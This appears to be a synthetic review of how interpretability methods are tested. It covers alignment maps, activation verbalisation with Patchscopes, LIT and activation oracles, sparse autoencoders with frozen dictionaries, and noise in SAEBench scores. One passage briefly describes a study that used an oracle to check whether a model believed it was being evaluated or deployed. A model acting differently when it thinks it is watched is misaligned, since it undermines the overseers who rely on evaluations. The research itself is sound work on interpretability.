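A different algorithm, which stored a copy of the first object and did all the comparing at the end, scored about 50% with every map. The first object still seems to be identifiable from the activations, so Sutter and colleagues attribute the low score to the RevNet's limited capacity. A low IIA does not rule out an algorithm either, since a larger map might succeed.

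Another task had two candidate algorithms that always give the same answer. One computes "(P and Q) or (Q and R)", and the other computes "Q and (P or R)". Linear maps fitted the second algorithm better in later layers, where IIA for the first approached 0.5. RevNets fitted both almost perfectly, so IIA could no longer distinguish them.

The largest experiments tested Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters on indirect object identification. In this task, a sentence introduces two people, such as Juana and Kristi, and ends with "Kristi gave it to". The correct next word is "Juana". The proposed algorithm's one internal variable records whether the giver is the first or the second person named. A swap should therefore make the model choose the other name whenever the giver is named first in one sentence and second in the other.

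Only the models with 160 million and 410 million parameters learned the task. But with RevNet maps, IIA was perfect on randomly initialised models of every size. It was lower on the fully trained 31- and 70-million-parameter models than on their random counterparts. Late in training, the activations of such small models may concentrate in a few directions, which would make the information harder for the map to extract.

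The 410-million-parameter model began to learn the task around training step 3,000. An eight-layer RevNet had near-perfect IIA at every checkpoint, including the one before training. RevNets with one or two layers reached that level only as training advanced. Linear maps came close only on the fully trained model, and their scores followed the model's own accuracy on the task.

These results depend on how well the map trains. Of five more seeds of the 410-million-parameter model, one failed to learn the task. Another learned it but yielded no good alignment, which Sutter and colleagues attribute to poor training of the map. For a random 31-million-parameter model, the map's loss stayed flat for about 2,000 steps and then fell suddenly. A researcher who stopped training during the plateau would have reported that no alignment existed.

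### New sentences with the same names

Sutter and colleagues measured IIA on held-out data, so the maps did not succeed by memorising training examples. In the matching-pairs task, every test used freshly drawn random vectors. A map that scores over 80% on this task with a random network must have learned a general way to work out from the activations whether two vectors match. Testing on held-out data does not catch this problem, because a map that has learned the algorithm itself generalises well.

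In the language-model experiments, the training and test sets shared names but no sentences. When Sutter and colleagues gave the two sets different names, the RevNet could no longer align the random 410-million-parameter model. On the trained model, the RevNet still had perfect IIA, and the linear map's IIA was reasonably high. The RevNet map for the random model had probably relied on the particular names, much as Hewitt and Liang's probes relied on words that recurred in the test text.

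This split separates the trained network from the random one, which the ordinary split did not. It is a promising control, but they tried it on only one model size. A larger map, or one trained on more names, might generalize to new names, and the matching-pairs result suggests that a sufficiently flexible map sometimes will.

### When a linear map is justified

Limiting the map restores some meaning to IIA, but Sutter and colleagues argue that the choice of limit rests on an assumption about how networks encode information. Researchers who swap individual neurons assume that each variable has its own neurons, while those who use a linear map assume that each variable occupies a linear subspace. Sutter and colleagues consider a linear map advisable if researchers have reason to believe that the features they are studying are encoded linearly. Otherwise, they see no principled way to trade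 the map's accuracy against its complexity, a problem that the debate over probe complexity also left unsolved.

The IIA of linear maps rose as the 410-million-parameter model learned the task, which favours linear maps. Sutter and colleagues share this intuition but say they cannot justify it formally. The argument may be circular, because it treats a map as trustworthy when its scores match what researchers already expected.

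Evidence from outside the study also supports linear maps. According to *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025), nobody has found a causal variable with a nonlinear representation in a pretrained large language model. The known exceptions come from smaller networks, such as recurrent networks that repeat sequences of symbols. Later work disputed another apparent exception, in a model trained on Othello games.

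Sutter and colleagues interpret the evidence differently, citing strong signs of nonlinear encoding in language models, including days of the week arranged in a circle and numbers in a helix. Part of the disagreement is about what "linear" means. A circle lies in a plane, so a linear map can isolate the two coordinates that contain it, even though no single direction represents the day.

Linear maps can also fail, so their successes are more informative. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) reports a linear search for the carry digit in two versions of an addition model. On held-out problems, swapping the supposed carry produced the predicted answer only 1.6% of the time in one version and 12.5% in the other. An unrestricted map might well have scored higher, but that would not have shown that the model represented the carry.

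Even linear maps have some capacity. An orthogonal matrix for activations with $n$ coordinates has $n(n-1)/2$ free parameters, or about 524,000 for the 410-million-parameter Pythia model, and the number grows with the size of the subject model. In some of the experiments, IIA with a linear map was higher than the network's own accuracy on the task, so the map may have learned part of the task itself. Linear maps therefore also need a random-network control. Korznikov and colleagues found in 2026 that causal tests of SAEs need similar controls when they edited models through frozen dictionaries.

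### Describing activations in words

In activation verbalisation, the component with too much capacity is a whole language model. Researchers insert activations from the subject model into a describing model, often a copy of the subject model, and ask it a question about them.

Patchscopes gives the describing model a prompt such as "The official currency of x" and replaces the activation at "x" with the subject model's activation for one token. This needs no training if both models are the same. Latent interpretation tuning (LIT) inserts the activations of every token at one layer and fine-tunes the describing model to answer questions about them.

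A correct answer might reflect what the subject model has computed, or the describing model might have recovered the input text from the activations and answered from its own knowledge. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, tested for the second possibility with a baseline that receives only the input text and the question. They call information privileged if one can get it from a model's internal states but not by prompting the model.

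They used six sets of factual questions from earlier work on verbalisation. In one example, the subject model reads a phrase about the New Zealand fifty-cent coin, and the describing model must name the country's currency. Llama 3.1 8B served as both models, and an answer counted as correct if it appeared in the first 20 tokens.

| Question | Patchscopes | LIT | Input text only | Reconstructed text only |
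|---|---|---|---|---|
| Currency of a country | 0.31 | 0.79 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| Country a food comes from | 0.21 | 0.45 | 0.58 | 0.59 |
| Athlete's position | 0.41 | 0.66 | 0.59 | 0.58 |
| Athlete's sport | 0.73 | 0.84 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| Company behind a product | 0.32 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.68 |
| Constellation of a star | 0.28 | 0.41 | 0.43 | 0.42 |
| Average | 0.38 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

*Accuracy. For Patchscopes and LIT, each figure is an average over activations from 15 layers.*

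The baseline matched LIT on average without access to activations. On Ministral 8B, a model of similar size from another company, the baseline scored 0.68 and LIT scored 0.61. On Llama, LIT was significantly better on the two questions about athletes. It may have used information from the activations, but LIT also trains the describing model to answer briefly, which helps under a 20-token limit.

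For the last column, Li and colleagues tested whether the activations contain the input text by training another copy of Llama to reconstruct it from the activations at layer 15. The reconstructions were almost word for word, and an ordinary Llama that read only these did as well as LIT. Reconstructions from a single token's activation were much rougher, but answers based on them still matched Patchscopes on about half the questions. The describing model may not literally reconstruct the text, but these questions cannot show that it does anything more.

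Li and colleagues also tried using different models for the two roles, so that the describing model would not share weights with the model it described. When they trained Ministral with LIT on Llama's activations, accuracy fell from 0.79 to 0.00 on currencies and from 0.84 to 0.20 on sports. They allow that better training might help. Even if it did, two describing models could give different descriptions of the same activations, and researchers would need some other way to decide which was right.

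### Facts about people who do not exist

A better test uses facts that only the subject model has learned. Li and colleagues invented 72 people, each with a country and a favourite food, drink, sport, board game and kind of music. They fine-tuned the subject model on about 36,000 biographies and interviews of these people, but gave none of these texts to the describing model. For the test, they gave the subject model only the sentence "My name is", followed by the person's name, and passed its activations to the describing model.

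They made three versions of the data. In the first, the facts suited the name, so Mohammad Aziz came from Pakistan and liked cricket. In the second, they shuffled the facts between people, and Aziz came from France and liked skiing. The third had made-up names, countries and games.

| Version | Fact | Input text only | Patchscopes | LIT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facts suit the name | Country | 0.36 | 0.17 | 0.72 |
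| Facts suit the name | Board game | 0.11 | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| Shuffled facts | Country | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.03 |
| Shuffled facts | Board game | 0.00 | 0.27 | 0.01 |
| Made-up facts | Country | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Made-up facts | Board game | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

LIT's describing model was naming the country that each name suggested. Someone who ran only the first version might conclude that LIT had read the subject model's knowledge, because it scored 0.72 on countries, twice the baseline's score. Shuffling the facts reduced the score to 0.03. When Li and colleagues marked the same model's answers against the original facts, which this subject model had never learned, LIT scored 0.94.

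Patchscopes scored 0.27 on shuffled board games for another reason. It had many attempts at each question, and extra attempts raise a score in much the same way as extra capacity. Li and colleagues inserted each activation at every layer of the describing model in turn and counted a question as correct if any output contained the answer. An ordinary Llama given the same number of guesses but no activations scored 0.19.

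The zeros on the made-up facts are harder to interpret. The subject model had learned these facts, since it recalled between 50% and 92% of them when asked directly, depending on the attribute. But its activations may not encode a person's favourite game when it reads only "My name is" and a name. If they don't, no describing model could recover the fact from them.

In a follow-up experiment, Li and colleagues made up 200 people and also trained the describing model on 160 of them. On the other 40, average accuracy over the six attributes was 0.24 for LIT and 0.35 for Patchscopes. A linear probe on the subject model's activations averaged 0.25. Each attribute had at most ten possible answers, so guessing would score about 0.10 or more, and the probe therefore found only weak traces of the facts. Some of LIT's failure may come from the activations rather than the describing model.

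Finally, they used a describing model that knew the made-up facts and a subject model that did not. If the descriptions reflected the subject model's knowledge, accuracy should have fallen to about the level of guessing. Instead, LIT averaged 0.27 and Patchscopes 0.37, slightly higher than before. This test is the counterpart of a random-network control, because the subject model lacks the knowledge being tested.

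### What a better test needs

These experiments suggest that a correct answer is evidence about the subject model only under certain conditions. The answer must not follow from the input text, even by stereotype, or be something the describing model learned in training. The subject model must be able to answer correctly, and a separate check, such as a probe, should show that the activations contain the answer. Li and colleagues suggest using facts from after the describing model's training data ends, or inputs to which the two models respond differently. If the describing model's answer changes to match the subject model's when it receives the activations, the activations probably caused the change.

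*Activation Oracles* (2025) used a version of the invented-people test on a new kind of describing model. An activation oracle is a copy of the subject model, fine-tuned on a broad mixture of tasks to answer questions about activations. The researchers trained it on activations from the original model, then applied it without further training to activations from a copy that had learned the invented facts. Accuracy for open-weight models rose from about 5% before oracle training to about 14% with the full mixture. Accuracy for Claude Haiku 3.5 was 35%, but the choice of training mixture made no clear difference there.

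The facts did not appear in the input text, and the oracles clearly beat Patchscopes on a version with two possible answers. The oracles therefore seem to extract some knowledge that exists only in the subject model's weights, which the earlier methods had failed to do. At 14% accuracy, however, a single answer is still usually wrong.

An oracle can also miss a concept that is present in the activations. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026), a study of blind spots in fine-tuned oracles, distinguishes between a concept's presence and the oracle's ability to put it into words.

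Researchers already use oracles for questions with no answer key. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) used an oracle to test whether a model believed it was being evaluated or deployed. The researchers took activations from three depths and presented the two options in both orders, in case the oracle favoured whichever came last. The input-only baseline is especially useful here. If a prompt looks like a test, a language model that reads only the prompt may also answer "evaluation", and the oracle's answer would then be weak evidence of what the subject model believed.

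## Dictionaries held at random values, 2026

An SAE also has a lot of capacity. Korznikov and colleagues trained SAEs on Gemma-2-2B with about 340 million weights each, half in the encoder and half in the decoder. In February 2026, they tested how much of an SAE's score depends on training those weights. They held the encoder or the decoder at, or near, random values and trained the rest.

The subject model was fully trained throughout, unlike the random networks of Heap and colleagues. A good score for a frozen dictionary therefore suggests only that a dictionary can score well without being learned, not that the network learned nothing.

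### Good reconstruction with few true features

Korznikov and colleagues began with artificial activations whose true features they knew. They packed 3,200 features into 100 dimensions and counted a feature as recovered if some decoder direction had a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with it.

They compared the TopK, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka architectures. BatchTopK keeps the largest activations across a whole batch rather than for each token, so some tokens get more latents than others. JumpReLU gives each latent its own threshold and sets activations below it to zero.

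| Architecture | Recovered, all features equally common | Recovered, a few common and many rare |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | 99.9% | 43% |
| BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka | Almost none | 7–9% |

The version with many rare features is closer to real language. The three weaker architectures explained about 71% of the variance on it but recovered fewer than 300 of the 3,200 features, all of them among the most common.

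Differences in how often features occur could partly reconcile these two figures. Suppose that feature frequencies follow Zipf's law, so that the tenth most common feature occurs a tenth as often as the most common one, and that all features are equally strong. The most common 9% of features then account for about 72% of all activity, and an SAE could explain most of the variance by learning only those. But frequency can't be the whole explanation, because the same three architectures recovered almost nothing when all features were equally common.

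TopK's success on simplified data counts against a general claim that SAEs fail. Korznikov and colleagues call this success an artefact of that data, because on real activations a frozen TopK SAE scored about as well as a trained one. But the scores used on real activations may be unable to detect the features that TopK recovers.

Other synthetic results favour TopK. It did best on SynthSAEBench, a test with more realistic correlations between features. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) used SAE decoders as starting points for a slower dictionary-learning method. A trained TopK decoder started at 0.87 on a measure of agreement with the true features and reached 0.94 within five rounds. A random dictionary started at 0.30 and took about 50 rounds to reach the same score. Decoders from ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs gave a smaller head start.

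### Three frozen baselines

Real activations have no answer key, so Korznikov and colleagues compared trained SAEs with three restricted versions.

- The Frozen Decoder has random directions that never change. Only the encoder learns.
- The Frozen Encoder computes each latent's activation from a fixed random projection. Only the decoder learns.
- The Soft-Frozen Decoder starts from random directions and can adjust them, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting value. The encoder learns freely.

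The random directions came either from a uniform distribution over all directions or from a normal distribution with the same covariance as the real activations. The main comparisons used whichever worked better, which was the covariance version for the Frozen Decoder and the uniform version for the other two. The covariance version is not entirely random, since it reflects which directions the activations vary along. With BatchTopK, it raised the Frozen Decoder's explained variance from 0.43 to 0.57.

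Each SAE trained on 500 million tokens of web text. For autointerp, GPT-4o-mini described 200 randomly chosen latents per SAE from up to 15 examples each. It then judged 100 sequences per latent. Half of them activated the latent, so guessing would score 0.5. The sample excluded latents that almost never fired, so having many of them did not lower an SAE's score.

| Version | Explained variance | Autointerp | Probing, one latent | Probing, five latents | Causal editing |
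|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Soft-Frozen Decoder | 0.79 | 0.88 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Frozen Decoder | 0.57 | Shown only in a chart | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Frozen Encoder | 0.48 | About 30% of latents above 0.7 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

*BatchTopK SAEs on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, at an L0 of 160.*

The abstract reports that the baselines match trained SAEs in interpretability (0.87 against 0.90), sparse probing (0.69 against 0.72) and causal editing (0.73 against 0.72). No single baseline achieves all three scores. The probing score comes from the Frozen Decoder and the other two from the Soft-Frozen Decoder, although the main text gives the soft version's interpretability score as 0.88. In a summary on Hugging Face, Korznikov and colleagues describe the frozen components as "never trained", which is not true of the soft version.

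The fully frozen baselines did much worse on some measures. With JumpReLU, the Frozen Decoder explained 0.58 of the variance, compared with 0.85 for the trained SAE. On causal editing with BatchTopK, Korznikov and colleagues report that the Frozen Decoder scored 0.57 to 0.62 at L0 values of 160 and above, though their table lists 0.55 at 160. The trained SAE scored 0.72 to 0.74 over the same range.

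The near-tie on probing also depends on using a single latent. With five latents, the trained SAE gained 13 points and the Soft-Frozen Decoder only 6. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that latents from frozen dictionaries complement one another less well.

### Other layers and another model

They repeated the comparison at a later layer of Gemma-2-2B and on Llama-3-8B.

| Model and layer | Version | Explained variance | Probing, one latent | Causal editing |
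|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 19 | Fully trained | 0.89 | 0.81 | 0.512 |
| | Soft-Frozen Decoder | 0.81 | 0.76 | 0.509 |
| | Frozen Decoder | 0.56 | 0.73 | 0.493 |
| | Frozen Encoder | 0.56 | 0.72 | 0.492 |
| Llama-3-8B, layer 16 | Fully trained | 0.81 | 0.77 | 0.533 |
| | Soft-Frozen Decoder | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.519 |
| | Frozen Decoder | 0.43 | 0.69 | 0.491 |
| | Frozen Encoder | 0.42 | 0.71 | 0.492 |

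*BatchTopK SAEs at an L0 of 160.*

The causal editing scores appear tied in every comparison, but the edits may have had almost no effect to measure. The scores come from RAVEL, which averages how often an edit changes the intended fact and how often it leaves the other facts unchanged. An edit that does nothing scores about 0 on the first measure and 1 on the second, for an average of about 0.5.

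One failed run supports this reading. On Llama, a JumpReLU SAE with a Frozen Decoder explained none of the variance and had exactly 50% accuracy on probing, yet it scored 0.485 on causal editing. The trained SAEs on Llama and at layer 19 of Gemma scored at most 0.05 higher, so their near-ties with the baselines are weak evidence that learning doesn't matter.

At layer 12 of Gemma, the test had more room to separate the dictionaries' scores. If 0.485 is a rough zero point there too, the trained SAE gained 0.235 over it and the Frozen Decoder gained 0.069, less than a third as much. The Frozen Encoder gained about two thirds as much as the trained SAE, and the Soft-Frozen Decoder gained as much as the trained SAE.

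RAVEL also has a fitted component, a mask that researchers train for each attribute to select which latents to copy from one input to the other. Like an alignment map, the mask is trained on whether the edit succeeds, so training may find a combination of latents that works even if no single latent stands for "country".

Korznikov and colleagues tested the Llama results for significance and found a significant drop in explained variance for every baseline and in causal editing for both fully frozen versions. For the Soft-Frozen Decoder, neither the probing gap nor the editing gap was significant. The scores may still differ, because its probing accuracy had a standard deviation of about 0.05 and the test could easily miss a real difference of a few points. Chanin has since examined how much of such gaps is noise.

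### Two of the scores ignore the decoder

Autointerp and sparse probing depend only on when each latent fires and how strongly, which the encoder computes. The decoder's directions affect the scores only indirectly, because during training the encoder learns to produce activations that suit them.

Freezing the decoder is therefore a mild intervention for these two scores. The Soft-Frozen Decoder's autointerp score of 0.88 comes from a fully trained encoder, so it mainly shows that good descriptions don't require freely learned directions. The Frozen Encoder is a much stricter test. About 30% of its latents scored above 0.7, while the trained SAE averaged 0.90.

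This agrees with the low fuzzing scores that Paulo and colleagues found for a completely untrained SAE in 2024. Together, the results suggest that autointerp scores depend heavily on learning in the encoder and only slightly on the decoder's directions.

Still, some Frozen Encoder latents are hard to dismiss. One responded to the names of sports teams, unlike the single-token latents that dominated the random networks. Korznikov and colleagues chose their examples from the highest-scoring latents, so they show the best that a random projection can find. Because the subject model was trained, it may already have grouped sports teams along some broad direction, and a random projection only had to overlap enough with that direction.

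### How random is a cosine of 0.8?

The Soft-Frozen Decoder is responsible for the closest matches, so the argument depends on whether its directions count as random. A direction $d$ at the limit consists of its random start $r$ and a learned part $u$ at right angles to it:

$$d = 0.8\,r + 0.6\,u$$

All three vectors have length 1, since $0.8^2 + 0.6^2 = 1$. The learned part has length 0.6, and training can point it anywhere in the remaining 2,303 dimensions.

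Korznikov and colleagues argue that such a decoder can't represent the model's features except by luck. They calculate that a given feature has a probability below $10^{-315}$ of lying within a cosine of 0.8 of any of the 73,728 starting directions. The calculation is right, but it shows only that a latent almost certainly can't point exactly along a given feature. If a feature is at right angles to $r$, training can still turn the latent's learned part towards it, which gives the latent a cosine of 0.6 with the feature. Two random directions in this space typically have a cosine of about 0.02. A latent at 0.6 therefore carries a lot of information about the feature, even though it would not count as a recovery in the synthetic test.

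They chose 0.8 after watching a JumpReLU SAE train. After 5% of training, its explained variance was already 0.80, compared with 0.86 at the end, and most decoder directions had barely moved. After 10%, explained variance was 0.82, and the cosines were concentrated near 0.8. They call this lazy training, meaning the SAE gets most of its reconstruction from small adjustments to a random start.

Their evidence supports this for reconstruction. *Reconstruction Converges Before Decoder Reproducibility in Sparse Autoencoders* describes a similar effect when compute is limited. Reconstruction could appear to have converged while the similarity between decoders trained from different seeds was still within 1.5% of that between random dictionaries.

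Decoders keep moving after reconstruction levels off. In *Where You Measure Decides What You Measure*, Noël (2026) trained TopK SAEs on Gemma-2-2B from the same starting directions, some with a free decoder and some with a soft-frozen one. The free decoder ended with a median cosine of 0.231 to its start, so almost all of a typical direction was learned. The soft-frozen decoder ended with a median of 0.800, exactly at its limit. At least half of its latents had therefore moved nearly as far as allowed, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that an SAE needs only tiny adjustments.

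Noël also measured how much each latent affects the network's output. He set the latents' contributions to zero one at a time and divided the resulting change in next-token probabilities by the size of the intervention. Latents from the trained SAE had 2.10 times the effect of those from an untrained one, but only 1.19 times the effect of those from a soft-frozen one. Noël attributes most of the advantage to the encoder. However, the soft-frozen SAE's decoder is also partly learned, so the comparison can't separate the encoder's contribution from the decoder's.

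The strictness of the limit also matters. In a matched comparison on the same latents, the free decoder had 1.11 times the effect of one held to a cosine of 0.8, with a 95% interval that includes 1 (0.98 to 1.27). It had 1.36 times the effect of one held to 0.9 (1.24 to 1.58), a tighter limit that leaves a learned part of length 0.44.

These ratios are limited by short training runs of 12 million tokens. Noël himself also notes that some of the difference between dictionaries may come from measuring them at different tokens. Researchers usually measure a latent's effect at the token where it fires most strongly, and that token is seldom the same in two dictionaries. Among his SAEs for Gemma-2-2B, a pair had the same token for only 13.9% of latents.

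### What random directions cover by luck

Korznikov and colleagues attribute the frozen dictionaries' probing scores to the "sheer scale of the dictionary". They argue that with tens of thousands of latents, some will correlate with a concept by chance. They don't calculate how large this effect should be, but a rough estimate is possible.

Take a concept that the network represents as one direction in $d$ dimensions. The cosine between that direction and a random one averages zero, with a standard deviation of about $1/\sqrt{d}$. The largest of $m$ draws from a normal distribution is about $\sqrt{2\ln m}$ standard deviations above the mean, so the best of $m$ random directions has

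$$\text{best cosine} \approx \sqrt{\frac{2 \ln m}{d}}$$

| Latents | 2,304 dimensions | 100 dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| 4,096 | 0.09 | 0.41 |
| 73,728 | 0.10 | 0.47 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.11 | 0.53 |

Gemma-2-2B's activations have 2,304 coordinates, so the closest of 73,728 random directions has a cosine of only about 0.10 with the concept. But activations may vary mostly within a much smaller set of directions. If only 100 dimensions matter, the rest of each random direction has little effect on what the latent reads, and the relevant cosine rises to about 0.47. (The formula slightly overstates the cosine when there are few dimensions.)

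A hypothetical probing task shows how much this helps. Suppose two equally common groups of texts differ by four standard deviations along the concept's direction, with equal normal noise in every relevant direction. A classifier that uses the concept's exact direction would be right 98% of the time. Its accuracy would fall to about 83% if it used a direction with a cosine of 0.47 to the concept's, and to about 58% with a cosine of 0.10. Random directions can therefore produce a respectable score if the activations have few effective dimensions.

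Width makes much less difference, because the best cosine depends on the logarithm of width. An 18-fold increase, from 4,096 latents to 73,728, raises the best cosine by only about 16%. This fits the SAEBench finding that sparse probing scores changed little with width. The dictionary's size alone is therefore unlikely to explain the frozen baselines' success, which may owe more to activations being concentrated in a few directions. Researchers could check this by training Frozen Encoders of several widths and comparing their probing scores.

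The estimate applies most directly to the Frozen Encoder, whose latents read random directions. Its single-latent accuracy of 0.64 was about 62% of the way from chance to the trained SAE's 0.72. The Frozen Decoder's encoder can learn to read whatever directions help, so its accuracy of 0.69 doesn't depend on random directions happening to be useful.

In the synthetic test, the best match for a given feature among 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions would have a cosine of about 0.40, well short of the 0.8 needed for recovery. Recovering 7–9% of the features is poor, but far better than chance.

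A latent whose random direction happens to lie close to a concept keeps its advantage on new texts, because the overlap is real. This differs from chance selection, in which a latent unrelated to the concept happens to match the labels in one sample of texts. For $m$ unrelated latents and $N$ labelled texts, the best correlation found by chance selection is about $\sqrt{2\ln(m)/N}$, or 0.15 for 73,728 latents and 1,000 texts, and it disappears on new texts.

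SAEBench measures probing accuracy on new texts, so chance selection can't inflate the reported score on average, and can even lower it if a latent that was selected by luck displaces a better one. Held-out data does not correct for random coverage, so researchers also need a frozen dictionary.

### Clustering as a baseline for reconstruction

An SAE with a frozen dictionary still has one part that learns. K-means clustering is a simpler baseline for reconstruction, with no encoder or decoder to train by gradient descent. It divides the activations into groups and replaces each activation with its group's average. In SAE terms, the group averages are the dictionary, and exactly one latent is active at a time, so L0 is 1.

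In an informal experiment on two layers of Pythia-70M, k-means explained 72% to 87% of the variance with about 4,000 or 16,000 clusters, chosen to match the SAEs' widths. Basic SAEs did about as well, and better ones often explained more than 90%. K-means after PCA also performed about as well as basic SAEs. On GPT-2, k-means with 3,072 clusters explained about 87%, compared with about 95% for an SAE with 32 active latents.

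Some of this is impressive only because explained variance sounds demanding. Naming one of 16,384 clusters takes 14 bits. If the activations were noise spread evenly over Pythia-70M's 512 dimensions, information theory would limit any 14-bit description to

$$1 - 2^{-2 \times 14/512} \approx 0.04$$

of the variance. Real activations are evidently far from that. They may form tight clusters, or most of their variance may lie along a few directions, and k-means would do well in either case.

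High explained variance is therefore weak evidence that activations are sums of sparse features, the assumption behind SAEs. It isn't evidence against the assumption either, because sums of sparse features can also form clusters, especially in small models where many features concern single tokens. The SAE's lead over the clusters is more informative. On GPT-2, the SAE left about 5% of the variance unexplained, compared with 13% for the clusters, though it could also use 32 latents per token instead of one.

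These experiments used small models, so they don't provide a clustering baseline for the Gemma and Llama results, but they suggest that the Frozen Decoder's 0.57 is unimpressive. Even when a trained encoder can combine 160 of a dictionary's directions at a time, the dictionary may still reconstruct activations less well than a single well-chosen average.

### Can a better SAE pull ahead?

A low test ceiling does not seem to explain why frozen and trained SAEs score alike on single-latent probing, because changing the encoder can raise the score substantially. *Size Doesn't Matter* (2026) made a latent's activation depend mainly on the cosine between its direction and the subject model's activation, and less on the length of the model's activation. On Qwen3-8B, this raised single-latent accuracy from 0.667 to about 0.81 over eight SAEBench datasets, while explained variance changed by at most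 0.4%. Results varied by about 0.01 between training seeds.

A gain of 14 points is several times the gap between the trained and frozen SAEs at layer 12 of Gemma, so the probing test can detect large differences between SAEs. The frozen baselines may have scored close to the standard SAEs because the standard SAEs isolate concepts poorly.

But the gain doesn't show that the new SAE learned better features, because a cosine-based encoder might improve a frozen dictionary's score just as much by detecting its random directions more cleanly. Training a frozen version with the same encoder would test this. The same comparison is a fair test of any new architecture, because it separates the architecture's contribution from what the dictionary learns.

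### How the conclusion changed

Korznikov and colleagues first concluded that SAEs in their current state "do not reliably decompose models' internal mechanisms", but their results on real activations don't establish this. If a trained SAE and a frozen one get the same score, the trained SAE may have learned nothing useful, or the score may not reflect what it learned. The synthetic test is more direct evidence that SAEs miss features, though TopK did much better on it than the others.

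In their ICML 2026 abstract, Korznikov and colleagues conclude instead that current metrics are "insufficient to certify that SAEs have learned meaningful features". They also report that three of the four architectures recovered 7–9% of the features, whereas in the earlier abstract they wrote that SAEs recover only 9%. In the discussion, they add that they do not mean the work as a verdict on SAEs as a paradigm.

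They now recommend that anyone proposing a new SAE train all three baselines on the same data with the same settings, and evaluate the baselines on every metric used to argue that the SAE learned something. They also recommend repeating the runs with several seeds where possible, and looking at the gap on each metric instead of declaring an overall pass or fail.

On this reading, explained variance at layer 12 of Gemma separates the trained SAE from all three baselines, and causal editing separates it from both fully frozen ones. Only the partly trained Soft-Frozen Decoder comes close to the trained SAE on autointerp and matches it on editing. Researchers who follow the protocol would learn more by training soft-frozen versions with several limits, such as 0.8, 0.9 and 0.95, and reporting how quickly each score falls as the learned part shrinks from 0.6 to 0.44 to 0.31.

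## Checking the metrics against noise and ground truth, 2026

Korznikov and colleagues base their case partly on a gap of 0.03 between trained and frozen SAEs on single-latent probing. If the score varies by that much when researchers repeat the test on the same SAE, the gap may be noise. And if better SAEs don't score higher, even a precisely measured gap isn't evidence about quality. Both problems could also undermine any claim that a larger dictionary or a stronger grader has inflated a score.

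In May 2026, Chanin checked six SAEBench scores against these conditions by repeating tests with new random seeds, tracking scores through training, and using artificial activations with known features. Two months later, van der Ben and colleagues measured how much autointerp scores depend on grading choices.

### Repeating the same test

Chanin ran each test five times on one public SAE for Gemma-2-2B with 65,000 latents. The SAE never changed, so any difference between runs came from the test. For two SAEs tested once each, the smallest difference that is reliable at the 95% level is

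$$\text{smallest reliable difference} = 2.78 \times \sqrt{2} \times s \approx 3.93\,s$$

Here $s$ is the standard deviation across the five runs. The factor $\sqrt{2}$ accounts for noise in both scores. The factor 2.78 comes from the t-distribution and corrects for estimating $s$ from only five runs.

| Score | Average | Standard deviation | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| sae-probes, one latent | 0.763 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
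| sae-probes, five latents | 0.800 | 0.002 | 0.008 |
| Sparse probing, one latent | 0.722 | 0.009 | 0.035 |
| Sparse probing, five latents | 0.852 | 0.003 | 0.012 |
| Autointerp | 0.839 | 0.004 | 0.016 |
| RAVEL | 0.706 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| SCR, 10 latents removed | 0.174 | 0.008 | 0.031 |
| SCR, 500 latents removed | 0.351 | 0.022 | 0.086 |
| TPP, 10 latents removed | 0.025 | 0.010 | 0.039 |
| TPP, 500 latents removed | 0.345 | 0.010 | 0.039 |

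Sae-probes is a newer version of sparse probing that uses 113 datasets instead of five. SCR and TPP are the two tests that remove latents and measure the effect on classifiers. At the usual setting of ten removed latents, the smallest reliable difference between TPP scores is larger than the score itself.

Averaging several runs per SAE lowers the thresholds. By Chanin's formula, the multiplier falls from 3.93 to 2.27 with three runs each and to 1.46 with five. The audit's text gives lower values, 1.6 and 1.0. These thresholds account only for noise in the test. Two SAEs trained the same way from different seeds will also differ, and repeating the test does not reduce that difference.

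Chanin's audit was not designed to study width, but it includes five runs on a second public SAE for the same layer, with 16,000 latents. Compared with the narrower SAE, the wider one scores 0.019 higher on autointerp, 0.034 lower on single-latent sparse probing and 0.113 lower on SCR. With five runs per SAE, all three differences exceed the noise, and those for autointerp and SCR match the direction of SAEBench's width trends. Single-latent accuracy on sae-probes is 0.763 for both. The comparison covers only one SAE at each width, and the two may differ in L0, but whether the wider one looks better, worse or the same clearly depends on the score used.

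### Scores during training

A quality score should generally rise as an SAE trains. Chanin trained four SAEs with 32,768 latents, two BatchTopK and two Matryoshka, on Gemma-2-2B for 1.5 billion tokens each and tested them at 28 points during training. Reconstruction, both kinds of probing, autointerp and RAVEL's overall score improved steadily.

TPP improved when the test removed ten latents or fewer, but both TPP and SCR declined for all four SAEs when 50 or more were removed. For both BatchTopK SAEs, SCR declined even at ten. A researcher using the usual settings on a common architecture could therefore conclude that training makes an SAE worse. That might be true, for example if training increases absorption. To determine whether the SAEs or the scores were at fault, researchers need a case where the right answer is known.

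Chanin used the same runs to measure how well each score separates different SAEs, dividing the spread between the four SAEs' averages by the variation from one checkpoint to the next. This ratio was 14.2 for squared error, 5.4 to 6.6 for sae-probes, 2.8 to 4.2 for ordinary sparse probing and 1.8 for autointerp. Squared error was therefore the steadiest score, but it is still fully exposed to a capacity confound because its best achievable value cannot get worse as a dictionary widens.

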